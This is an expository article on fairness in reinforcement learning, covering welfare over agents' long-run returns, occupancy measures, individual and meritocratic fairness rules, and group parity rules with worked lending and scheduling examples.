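# Fairness across agents' long-run returns in reinforcement learning, and how it differs from individual and group fairness

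## Decisions over time that pay several parties

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with long series of decisions. A program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a way of acting that collects a lot of reward in the long run. Often the decisions reward several parties differently. For example, a scheduler divides a machine among waiting jobs, a mobile network divides its capacity among phones, and a firm decides year after year whom to interview. Fairness in reinforcement learning concerns how the program should treat these parties. Under one family of definitions, value-based fairness, a way of acting is fair if it distributes well the total reward each party can expect over the whole run of decisions. Other definitions concern single decisions, people who resemble each other, or groups such as men and women.

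### The model with a single reward

Nearly all of this work uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical model with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). At each step a decision-maker observes the state and picks an action, a reward follows, and the world moves to its next state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still affects the future. To make up for a long wait fairly, for example, a scheduler needs the length of the wait in its state, or some other memory of it.

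A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run. A plain sum works if the run stops after a fixed number of steps. If the run never stops, the sum can be infinite, so later rewards are usually discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

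Chance makes the return vary from run to run, so the theory works with averages. The value function V(s) is the expected return of a policy that starts in state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. The two fit together in the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next:

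V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For the best policy, the average over actions gives way to a maximum: V⋆(s) is the largest Q⋆(s, a) that any action offers.

An exercise in the textbook chapter illustrates the equation. From the top state, going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. Always going left is worth 1/(1 − γ²), and always going right is worth 2γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 these values are 5.26 and 9.47, so going right is better. The two are equal at γ = 0.5, and going left is better below that. At γ = 0.9, going left once and then always right is worth 1 + 0.81 × 9.47 = 8.67, which is less than 9.47. This one-step check is enough to prove that always going right is optimal, without comparing whole policies. With one reward, there is also always a policy that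 does at least as well as every other from every state, so "the best policy" has a clear meaning.

When the decision-maker knows the rewards and probabilities, finding that policy is called planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines reinforcement learning as finding an approximately optimal policy by interacting with the environment, without a full model of it.

### A reward for each agent

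In textbook reinforcement learning, a reward is a single number, and Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of these rewards. The hypothesis is most natural when there is only one party to please. With several, the obvious change is to have each action give a vector of rewards, with one entry per party.

In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the agent is whoever learns and acts, and they note that engineers would say "controller". From here on, "agent" means any party with its own reward function, whether or not it acts, and "controller" means a single decision-maker who chooses the policy for all the agents.

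The states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same, but taking action a in state s now gives a reward of r₁(s, a) to agent 1, r₂(s, a) to agent 2 and so on. Each agent i has its own value function Vᵢ and action-value function Qᵢ, all defined under the same policy. Once the policy is fixed, each Vᵢ satisfies its own Bellman equation, so the N value functions can be computed separately, each in the same way as with a single reward.

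One policy may give two agents the values (4, 0) and another (0, 1), and neither is better for both. An "optimal policy" is therefore undefined until somebody decides how to rank such vectors. A welfare function ranks them by turning each vector into one number. In *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) define the problem as finding the policy that maximises the welfare of all the value functions from the start state. They also hold that society, governments and the groups affected should choose the welfare function, rather than the designers of algorithms. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise scores a policy by a welfare function of its vector of expected returns.

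The simplest welfare function is the sum of the agents' values. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2024), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent MDP Using Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximising this sum is the same as solving an ordinary one-reward problem with reward r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N, so the Bellman equation and all the standard methods apply. They do not apply to most welfare functions that depend on how value is distributed among the agents, such as the alpha-fair family that Ju and colleagues use, and this is the main technical difficulty of the subject.

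The entries of the vector can represent either users or the objectives of a single decision-maker. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) contrasts two papers from overlapping teams, one using objectives and the other users. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) describes the user version, in which each entry is one user's utility. Both versions use the same mathematics, but they differ morally, because a car controller that neglects fuel economy for the sake of speed makes a lopsided trade-off without wronging anyone. Arguments for equality between people therefore apply to objectives only by analogy.

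### Who does the acting

Cousins and colleagues call the parties "beneficiaries" to distinguish those whom a system affects from the one who acts. In their setting, the beneficiaries have preferences, in the form of reward functions, but the controller makes every choice.

In the other setting, each agent acts for itself. Ju and colleagues give the example of a wireless network, where a device can raise its own data rate by transmitting at higher power, but this causes interference for its neighbours. A base station could act as the controller and set all the power levels. If each device sets its own level instead, the value to each depends on the policies of all the others, and there may be no single policy to optimise. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that optimality may then mean a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own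 policy.

An equilibrium is stable, but it can be very unequal, and an equal outcome may not be an equilibrium. A controller can give up some of one agent's return to raise another's, whereas an agent that maximises only its own return has no reason to.

Ju and colleagues remark that their model covers agents that act, as well as passive ones, if an "action" is read as the joint action, the list of what every agent does. The controller still chooses the joint action, and they distinguish their problem from most multi-agent reinforcement learning for this reason.

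### Counting visits: the occupancy measure

A policy affects the agents' values in a tangled way, because an early choice changes which later choices ever come up. The occupancy measure removes the tangle. For a run of H steps, Ju and colleagues define qₕ(s, a) as the probability that at step h the process is in state s and the controller takes action a. Agent i's value is then

Vᵢ = Σ rₕ,ᵢ(s, a) · qₕ(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions.

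The rewards are constants, so each agent's value is a linear function of the occupancy measure q. If one occupancy measure is halfway between two others, each agent's value under it is halfway between that agent's values under the other two.

A policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure but not in its action probabilities. Consider a two-step problem where taking action a at the first step leads to a second state, taking a there gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives nothing. A policy that takes a with probability x at the first step and y at the second has value xy. The policy x = y = 1 has value 1 and x = y = 0 has value 0, but averaging their probabilities gives x = y = ½, which has a value of only ¼. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy that reaches the second state half the time and always takes a there. This policy has x = ½ and y = 1, so its value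 is ½, the average of the two original values.

Ju and colleagues list three conditions that a table of numbers q must meet to be an occupancy measure: no entry is negative, the entries for the first step match the starting state, and the probability of being in a state at step h equals the total probability of moving into it from step h − 1. Any q that meets these conditions is the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing qₕ(s, a) by the total for state s at step h recovers that policy. Since all the conditions are linear, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions.

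Infinite-horizon problems have their own versions of q. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the discounted version, in which q measures the discounted time the process spends on each state-action pair and the corners of the polytope come from deterministic policies. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales the same measure to relative frequencies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the long-run fraction of time spent on each pair, and each objective is again linear in this measure for a policy that does not change over time.

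In all these versions, the vectors of values that a controller can achieve form a convex set, so if it can achieve two vectors, it can achieve every mixture of them. Choosing a fair policy means choosing a point in that set.

### Two jobs, one machine

Ju and colleagues describe the smallest case in which the choice matters, where two jobs compete for a single machine. Suppose each turn on the machine earns 4 if job 1 has it and 1 if job 2 has it, and the waiting job earns nothing. This problem has one state and two actions, with reward vectors (4, 0) and (0, 1). A problem with a single state is called a multi-armed bandit. The jobs are passive agents and the scheduler is the controller.

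Let p be the share of turns that job 1 gets. The long-run occupancy measure is the pair (p, 1 − p), and the average returns per turn are 4p for job 1 and 1 − p for job 2.

| Share of turns for job 1 | Job 1, per turn | Job 2, per turn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| p = 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| p = 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| p = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which is largest at p = 1. A controller that maximises it gives job 1 every turn, and job 2 waits forever. Better learning or more data would not change this, since giving job 2 a turn means giving up a reward of 4 for a reward of 1.

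Averages per turn are convenient, but totals and discounted values give the same ratio between the jobs if the scheduler gives job 1 each turn with a fixed probability p. The expected totals over 100 turns are 400p and 100(1 − p), and the expected discounted values with a discount factor of 0.9 are 40p and 10(1 − p). A schedule that keeps changing, however, may have no long-run share p. If job 1 gets the machine for one turn, job 2 for the next ten, job 1 for the next hundred and so on, job 1's share to date keeps swinging between roughly 9% and 91%.

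### What separates one notion of fairness from another

Reuel and Ma go through at least eight definitions of fairness in reinforcement learning. Four questions help to tell such definitions apart.

Definitions of fairness in reinforcement learning differ partly in what they compare, which may be actions, people, groups or agents. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) lists several distinct notions: a rule by Jabbari and colleagues (2017) against favouring an action unless it leads to higher long-term reward, the welfare approach of Cousins and colleagues, and limits on the difference in performance between pairs of groups.

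It also matters whose reward counts. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) uses hiring as its running example. The reward is the firm's, for instance whether an interview leads to a hire. Applicants are the options the firm chooses among, and the reward doesn't include what an interview is worth to them. In the two-job problem, by contrast, the rewards belong to the jobs.

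Fairness definitions also differ in whether they apply to each decision, each run or the long-run average, and a policy can be fair by one of these standards and unfair by another. Gajane and colleagues report that fairness constraints that ignore a decision's later effects can harm parts of the population.

Finally, fairness can be a constraint or the objective. The scheduler could maximise the sum while requiring that job 2 earn at least 0.5 per turn, which gives p = 1/2. Or, instead of the sum, it could maximise a function of 4p and 1 − p that favours an even spread.

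Ju and colleagues sort earlier work into three broader classes. Individual fairness requires treating similar individuals similarly, or not choosing a worse action over a better one. Group fairness requires policies that are fair to a group of users. The third class models fairness as a constraint that the policy must satisfy. They distinguish their own approach from all three because it seeks fairness among different agents' value functions, which are their long-term returns.

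The classes overlap. Ju and colleagues classify a 2021 paper by Wen, Bastani and Topcu as group fairness. Cousins and colleagues describe the same paper as learning under parity constraints on each group's value function, so it concerns group fairness, uses constraints and addresses long-term returns. An agent can also be a group, since the beneficiaries that Cousins and colleagues consider include racial, gender and religious groups.

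## Individual fairness: similar people and better options

Individual fairness can mean treating similar people similarly or never favouring a worse option over a better one. The two rules have separate origins, but researchers first developed both for settings where a decision does not affect what happens next, and later extended them to longer runs of decisions.

### Similar people, similar treatment

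Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the first rule for classification, with examples such as choosing which credit card to show a visitor to a website. Their classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. A distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 expresses how much two people differ for the purpose of the task. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

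D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. With two outcomes and the simplest choice of D, this is the difference between two probabilities. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and one gets the loan with probability 0.7, the other's probability must lie between 0.6 and 0.8. A fixed cut-off breaks the rule, because it gives probability 1 to an applicant just above the line and 0 to a near-identical one just below. Mathematicians call this kind of limit on how quickly a function can change a Lipschitz condition.

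Giving everyone the same probabilities always satisfies the rule, so the rule alone does not determine which classifier to use. Among the classifiers that satisfy it, Dwork and colleagues choose the one with the lowest expected loss to the company. Finding it means solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

Nearly all of the ethical judgement lies in choosing the distance d. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, and expect it to come from a regulator or a civil rights organisation rather than from the company. They call justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual fairness is still less common in deployed systems than group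 fairness, and attributes this to the difficulty of specifying similarity.

Some algorithms learn to treat similar people similarly without being given a measure of similarity. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018), Gillen, Jung and colleagues imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot put the measure into numbers, and so only flags violations. If the hidden measure is a standard kind of weighted distance, the number of violations their algorithm commits grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best fair policy, grows as √T. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) also relies on an auditor who spots violations.

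### Similarity over a series of decisions

In a contextual bandit, a new person arrives at each round and the decision-maker sees some facts about them, the context, before acting. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, apply Dwork's rule to the case of two actions. If p(x) is the probability of the first action for a person with context x, they require

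|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of possible contexts. A smaller L makes the rule stricter. The policy can no longer jump from "reject" to "approve" at a boundary, so it has to randomise in a zone around it.

Suppose, for example, that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that approving an applicant earns the lender x − ½ more than rejecting them. Without the rule, the lender approves everyone above ½, which earns an average of 0.125 more per applicant than rejecting everyone. With L = 5, the best fair policy raises the chance of approval in a straight line from 0 at x = 0.4 to 1 at x = 0.6. The rule loses the lender an average of 1/(24L²) per applicant, so halving L quadruples the loss, which is about 0.0017 at L = 5.

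Learning the fair policy can lose much more reward than following it. For a model where rewards depend linearly on d features, Xue and colleagues get a regret of order √T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term appears only for d ≥ 4. Without fairness, the regret would be about √T. With ten features, the second term is T^(8/9), which is nearly proportional to T. The regret grows faster with more features because the learner has to find the best shape for the random zone all along the boundary, and each added feature gives the boundary another dimension. For one common distance, they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

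Their rule equalises chances rather than outcomes, so two near-identical applicants may still get different answers. It also leaves open how to treat applicants who arrive before the lender has learned much. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) considers two ways of extending Dwork's rule over time. Fairness-across-time compares each decision with those before and after it. Fairness-in-hindsight compares each decision only with earlier ones, and lets a lender grow more generous but not treat a new applicant much worse than a similar earlier one. A learner can therefore start cautiously and become more lenient as it gathers evidence.

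Comparing everyone with everyone else soon becomes impractical, so *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* computes individual fairness over a sliding window of recent decisions. It leaves sensitive features such as gender out of the distance measure, because otherwise a difference in gender could make two applicants count as dissimilar and so justify treating them differently.

Under all these rules, fairness depends on how the decision-maker treats people relative to one another when it decides about them, not on the total each person gains over a whole run.

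### Never favouring the worse option

The second rule, often called meritocratic fairness, comes from Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*. In their main example, a lender chooses at each round among k loan applicants, one from each of k populations. Applicant j has context xⱼ, and the applicant's quality is fⱼ(xⱼ), the reward the lender can expect from choosing them. If πⱼ is the probability of choosing applicant j, the rule is that, with high probability, in every round and for every pair,

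πⱼ > πᵢ only if fⱼ(xⱼ) > fᵢ(xᵢ).

Under this rule, two equally good applicants must have equal chances of being chosen. The rule compares applicants by expected reward, so nobody has to design a similarity measure. A lender who always picks the best applicant and breaks ties evenly is fair by this standard, so the rule is fully consistent with the company's aims, whereas Dwork's rule matters only where it conflicts with them.

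The conflict appears when the lender does not yet know who is best. A learner that cannot tell which of two options is better must give them equal probabilities, since favouring either might be a mistake. This requirement also extends along chains of options. If the plausible range for A overlaps the range for B, and B's overlaps C's, all three need the same probability, even if A is clearly better than C. Joseph and colleagues use these chains to build an algorithm for the case without contexts. It needs on the order of k³ rounds before its regret guarantee becomes useful, compared with k for ordinary algorithms, and they prove that no fair algorithm can do better. With contexts, the gap can be exponential, for example when the reward depends on whether an applicant meets every condition on an unknown list.

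Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, 2017) object that the meritocratic rule lets a decision-maker choose a slightly better group every time, or choose at random when one group is far better. They propose calibrated fairness, under which the probability of choosing an option equals the probability that it turns out best. In their example, option 1 always pays 1, while option 2 pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Option 1 has the higher average reward (1 versus 0.8), so the meritocratic rule allows always choosing it. Calibrated fairness requires choosing option 1 with probability 0.6 and option 2 with probability 0.4, which lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.92.

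A learner cannot be perfectly calibrated before it knows the options, so Liu and colleagues add up how far each option's selection probability falls below its calibrated level over T rounds. With k options, their algorithm keeps this total to roughly (kT)^(2/3). It also satisfies a version of Dwork's rule in which options with similar reward distributions get similar probabilities. In both cases, an option's quality is still its reward to the chooser.

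### From immediate reward to Q⋆

In a bandit, choosing an option now does not change what is available later. In a Markov decision process it can, so a fairness rule based on immediate reward can prevent a policy from favoring the action that is better in the long run. In the textbook problem from earlier, going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 one step later. Going right is better in the long run when γ = 0.9, but a policy that is fair in terms of immediate reward is not allowed to go right more often than left.

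Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure an action's quality by its optimal long-run value, Q⋆(s, a). They define one exact rule and two looser ones. In the table, πₜ(a) is the probability that the learner takes action a at round t, given its current state s and everything it has seen. The number α is a tolerance, unrelated to the α in alpha-fairness.

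| Notion | Whenever | The learner must have |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fairness | Q⋆(s, a) ≥ Q⋆(s, a′) | πₜ(a) ≥ πₜ(a′) |
| Approximate-choice fairness | Q⋆(s, a) ≥ Q⋆(s, a′) | πₜ(a) ≥ πₜ(a′) − α |
| Approximate-action fairness | Q⋆(s, a) > Q⋆(s, a′) + α | πₜ(a) ≥ πₜ(a′) |

For any decision process the learner faces, each condition must hold in all rounds and states and for all pairs of actions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the learner's observations.

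In the textbook problem with γ = 0.9, Q⋆ is 9.47 for going right and 8.67 for going left. Exact fairness requires the learner to go right at least half the time. Approximate-choice fairness with α = 0.1 lets the learner go left up to 55% of the time. Approximate-action fairness with α = 1 doesn't restrict the choice, because the two values differ by 0.8, which is less than α.

A policy that chooses evenly among the best actions is both optimal and exactly fair. Choosing evenly among all actions is also fair, but usually far from optimal. It is difficult to move from the second policy to the first without breaking the fairness rule while learning.

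### What fairness costs while learning

Jabbari and colleagues show how hard this can be with a chain of n states and two actions. Going right moves the learner to the next state, or keeps it in place if it is already at the last one. Going left sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of ½ except the last, which gives either ½ or 1, and the learner has to reach it to find out which.

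If the last state pays ½, all actions are equally good everywhere, and exact fairness requires always choosing left and right with equal probability. The learner cannot rule this out until it reaches the end, so until then it must flip a fair coin at every step. One "left" undoes all its progress, so it needs n − 1 "rights" in a row, which takes 2ⁿ − 2 steps on average. For a chain of 20 states that is about a million steps, whereas a learner free to keep going right needs 19.

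With k actions, only one of which leads forward, the time grows on the order of kⁿ. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms reach near-optimal behaviour in a number of steps polynomial in n. Requiring fairness therefore makes the learning problem intractable for large n, even though the optimal policy is itself fair.

Approximate-choice fairness barely helps, because the lower bound is still exponential in the number of states. The learner can slightly favour one action, but it still needs a long unbroken run. The bound becomes (k/(1 + kα))ⁿ, which for k = 2, α = 0.1 and n = 20 is roughly 27,000 instead of a million.

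Approximate-action fairness does better because of discounting. In a long chain, a reward at the far end adds almost nothing to the value of going right at the start. Once the actions' values differ by less than α, the rule no longer applies. Jabbari and colleagues still prove a lower bound of order k^(c/(1−γ)), for a constant c between ½ and 1, using a chain just short enough for the difference to exceed α. Their proof states only briefly that the learner must still choose evenly. In that chain alone, always going right would satisfy the looser rule, so the proof must depend on the requirement that the learner be fair in every other decision process it might be facing.

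This bound grows rapidly as γ approaches 1. With two actions, k^(1/(1−γ)) is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues treat γ as a constant, which makes the bound look mild.

Their algorithm Fair-E³ satisfies approximate-action fairness and has the same exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ). It adapts E³, Kearns and Singh's earlier algorithm, which divides states into "known" and "unknown" ones. In an unknown state, Fair-E³ takes a series of uniformly random actions, which is always fair. After enough of these random walks from a state, it can estimate the rewards, transition probabilities and Q⋆ there, and the state becomes known. In a known state, it computes one policy for reaching unknown states and another for collecting reward in the known ones. It follows the first if that policy is likely enough to reach an unknown state, and the second otherwise.

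Both policies use only actions whose estimated Q⋆ is close to the highest in that state. None of these actions is worse than another by more than α, so the algorithm can choose any of them without breaking the rule. Many faster algorithms try uncertain actions first, on the optimistic assumption that they may be good, and this often violates fairness.

Fair-E³ reaches near-optimal behaviour in a number of steps of order

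n⁵ · T⋆ · k^(1/(1−γ) + 5) / (min(α⁴, ε⁴) · ε² · (1 − γ)¹²),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted shortfall from the optimum, and T⋆ is roughly the time the optimal policy needs to settle into its long-run pattern. The number of states now enters only as n⁵. The guarantee is still mainly of theoretical interest, since at γ = 0.9 the factor (1 − γ)¹² alone multiplies the number of steps by a trillion. Jabbari and colleagues say they made no attempt to optimise the formula.

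### Whose long-run reward?

This rule resembles value-based fairness in that Q⋆ includes rewards far into the future, but those rewards are the decision-maker's. In the hiring example that Jabbari and colleagues use, the reward is the effect of a hire on the firm's productivity.

Suppose a firm hires one of the same two applicants every year. Ana would bring the firm 10 and Ben 9, and hiring either has no effect on later years. Always hiring Ana satisfies the rule, and Ben's return over the whole run is 0. This holds whether the job would be a small convenience to Ben or lift him out of poverty, because Q⋆ does not include what he gains from it. If the firm's figures were swapped, the rule would favour Ben, although nothing would have changed for either applicant. A notion of fairness can therefore be long-term without taking into account the long-term return of anyone it is meant to protect.

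FAReL argues that when the reward is the company's, a meritocratic rule may not be fair from the point of view of the people it affects. One of its examples is a card company that checks more transactions from one continent because fraud is more common there. The extra checks may serve the company's long-run reward, but they burden honest customers on that continent.

The rule differs from value-based fairness in two other ways. It uses Q⋆, which assumes optimal behaviour after the current action and so may not match the return of the policy in use. It also compares only actions available in the same state. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether the rule could be extended across time without a large loss of performance.

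Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which they call "conditional discrimination". The rule forbids favouring a worse option but never requires favouring a better one. A firm can therefore always hire from group A when A's candidate is better, and toss a coin when B's is. If each group has the better candidate half the time, A gets 75% of the jobs and B 25%. They accept that their rule is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. That makes their lower bounds more striking, since even so weak a requirement can be prohibitively hard to meet.

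The rule does protect people to some extent during learning. Jabbari and colleagues apply it to every decision because learning can take a long time, and the people affected early on could otherwise be badly mistreated. Even the approximate-action version requires a firm to learn about unfamiliar populations before it favours the ones it knows.

Dwork's rule could also take long-run consequences into account, given a similarity measure that does. Bisimulation metrics are one candidate. They treat two states as close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to similar places:

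d(s, s′) = maxₐ ( |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) )

W is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. W measures that distance with d itself, so one starts from a rough guess for d and applies the formula repeatedly until d stops changing. If two loan applicants lead to the same future whatever the bank does, and lending to one earns the bank 0.2 more than lending to the other, the distance between them is 0.2. The optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between them.

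If r is the bank's profit, though, this measure has the same limitation as Q⋆, because it treats two equally profitable applicants as identical even if one needs the loan far more. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) give each group its own reward function and transition probabilities. They use the metric to bring the groups' expected returns closer together, so their method addresses group fairness rather than individual fairness.

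## Group fairness: from equal decisions to equal long-run returns

Group fairness rules compare averages between groups, defined by an attribute such as sex or race, instead of comparing individuals. They require these averages to be equal or nearly equal. The early rules compare decisions, while later ones compare what each group receives over a whole run, which makes them similar to value-based fairness.

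### Two rules for a single decision

Let G be a person's group (0 or 1), D the decision (1 for acceptance) and Y the outcome the decision-maker cares about, such as whether the person would repay a loan (1 for yes). Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

P(D = 1 | G = 0) = P(D = 1 | G = 1)

Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among people whose outcome would be good:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1)

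Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and a stricter rule, equalised odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equalised odds also requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people whose outcome would be bad.

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in the other. A bank that lent to exactly the people who would repay would satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds, but its acceptance rates of 80% and 40% would violate demographic parity. To equalise the rates, it would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not. Equal opportunity avoids this by taking the difference in repayment as given, even if past discrimination caused it.

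### How parity can do harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to people after the decision. In their model, someone with credit score x repays a loan with probability p(x). Repaying changes the score by c₊, which is positive, and defaulting changes it by c₋, which is negative. A loan therefore changes the borrower's score by an average of

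Δ(x) = c₊ · p(x) + c₋ · (1 − p(x)).

If n(x) is the share of a group with score x, and the bank lends to a fraction τ(x) of them, the group's mean score changes by

Δμ = Σₓ n(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x).

Liu and colleagues define active harm as a negative Δμ, and relative harm as a Δμ lower than it would be if the bank simply maximised profit.

For example, suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, so that it profits only from borrowers with p above 0.8. Repaying adds 75 points to a score and defaulting takes off 150, so a loan helps a borrower on average if p is above ⅔. Group A is nine times as large as group B. In A, 70% of people have p = 0.9 and 30% have p = 0.7. In B, 20% have p = 0.9, 20% have p = 0.7 and 60% have p = 0.2. The bank maximises profit under each rule:

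| Rule | Loans per 100 people in A | Loans per 100 people in B | Mean score change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 20 | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 68 | 40 | +12.0 |
| Demographic parity | 70 | 70 | −19.5 |

Under demographic parity, the bank lends to 70% of each group because its profit on the large group outweighs its losses on the small one. Thirty of the 70 loans in B go to people who will probably default, and these borrowers lose an average of 105 points each. Under equal opportunity, the bank happens to stop lending in B just before it reaches them.

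Equal opportunity can also do harm if the numbers in the example are changed. Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise a group's mean score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Maximising profit never lowers the mean score, provided that the repayment probability at which the bank breaks even is at least as high as the one at which a borrower's expected score stays the same (0.8 and ⅔ in the example). In a simulation with FICO credit scores from 2003, demographic parity lowered the black group's expected score and equal opportunity did not.

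The harm comes from lending too much, so it depends on how accurately the bank judges applicants' ability to repay. If the bank underestimates this ability in a disadvantaged group, the extra loans go to better borrowers than it thinks, and parity does harm in fewer cases. The model also assumes that a refusal does not harm the applicant, and it covers only one round of lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates repeated lending. In its simulations, both rules eventually lead both groups to a good state, although demographic parity temporarily harms the advantaged group. The best policy depends on the task and the starting conditions.

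In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo ask when a fairer policy is also better for the lender, if each policy is judged on the population it has created. Their lender minimises (1 − λ) times its own loss plus λ times the loss of the worse-off group. The answer depends on applicants at the lender's break-even point, where accepting and refusing lead to the same loss for the lender today. If accepting such applicants from the disadvantaged group leads to a lower loss for the lender next time than refusing them would, then for every λ below a certain level, some larger λ would be at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them.

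However, the lender's gain does not always benefit applicants. If the lender's loss is the number of wrong predictions, it can fall because people have become less creditworthy, since near-certain defaulters are easy to classify.

### Parity of returns

A natural response to delayed harm is to apply the parity rule to the whole run. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, give applicants a reward ρ(s, a) of their own, separate from the bank's. If V_g is the expected discounted sum of these rewards for a person who starts in group g, their long-run version of demographic parity is

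(1 − γ) · |V_maj − V_min| ≤ ε,

where "maj" and "min" stand for the majority and the minority. The factor 1 − γ turns a discounted sum into an average per step. The bank maximises its own reward among the policies that meet this condition.

The bank's reward and each V_g are linear in the occupancy measure, so with finitely many states and a group attribute that never changes, a linear program finds the best fair policy. That policy may have to randomise, which is never necessary with a single reward and no constraint.

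Wen and colleagues tested the idea in a lending simulation based on FICO data, in which each refusal makes an applicant less able to repay later. Applicants get a reward of 1 whenever the bank offers them a loan. A race-blind policy earned the bank 10.43 and left a gap of 0.42 in the average rate of loan offers. A policy that enforced parity as if decisions never changed applicants earned 10.41 with a gap of 0.14. Long-run parity with ε = 0.1 earned 10.40 and met its target. In this simulation, long-run parity closed most of the gap and reduced the bank's reward by 0.3%, but planning ahead accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Wen and colleagues chose the parameters that determine how applicants change by hand.

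Under ρ, a loan that ruins one of these applicants counts as much as a loan they repay. Long-run parity of loan offers would therefore not rule out the harm that Liu and colleagues found. To rule it out, ρ would have to include the loan's effect on the borrower.

Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, drop the separate reward for the decision-maker. Each group has its own Markov decision process, with the same states and actions but possibly different starting points, transition probabilities and rewards. In a film recommender, for instance, the reward is the user's rating. Return parity requires

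|V₀ − V₁| ≤ ε,

where V_g is group g's expected return from its own starting distribution under its own policy π_g. Subject to this condition, the controller maximises the average of V₀ and V₁, weighted by group size.

Sometimes no policy can achieve return parity. Chi and colleagues give an example with two states that nobody can leave. One gives a reward of c(1 − γ) at every step and the other gives none. If group 0 starts in the first state and group 1 in the second, the gap between their returns is c under every policy.

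### Where a gap in returns comes from

To find out what a controller can change, Chi and colleagues split the gap into three parts. Let m_g(s) be the share of discounted time that group g spends in state s, and R the largest possible size of a reward. Then

|V₀ − V₁| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · ( max |r₀ − r₁| + R · E‖π₀ − π₁‖ + dist(m₀, m₁) ).

The reward term, max |r₀ − r₁|, is the largest difference between the rewards the two groups get for the same action in the same state. In the policy term, ‖π₀ − π₁‖ adds up the differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, and E averages this sum over the states that one of the groups visits. The state term, dist(m₀, m₁), measures how differently the groups divide their time among states, by taking a chosen class of functions that includes the reward functions and finding the largest difference between any one function's average under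 m₀ and its average under m₁.

The proof starts with group 0's return and replaces r₀ with r₁, then π₀ with π₁, then m₀ with m₁, which gives group 1's return. Each term bounds the change from one replacement.

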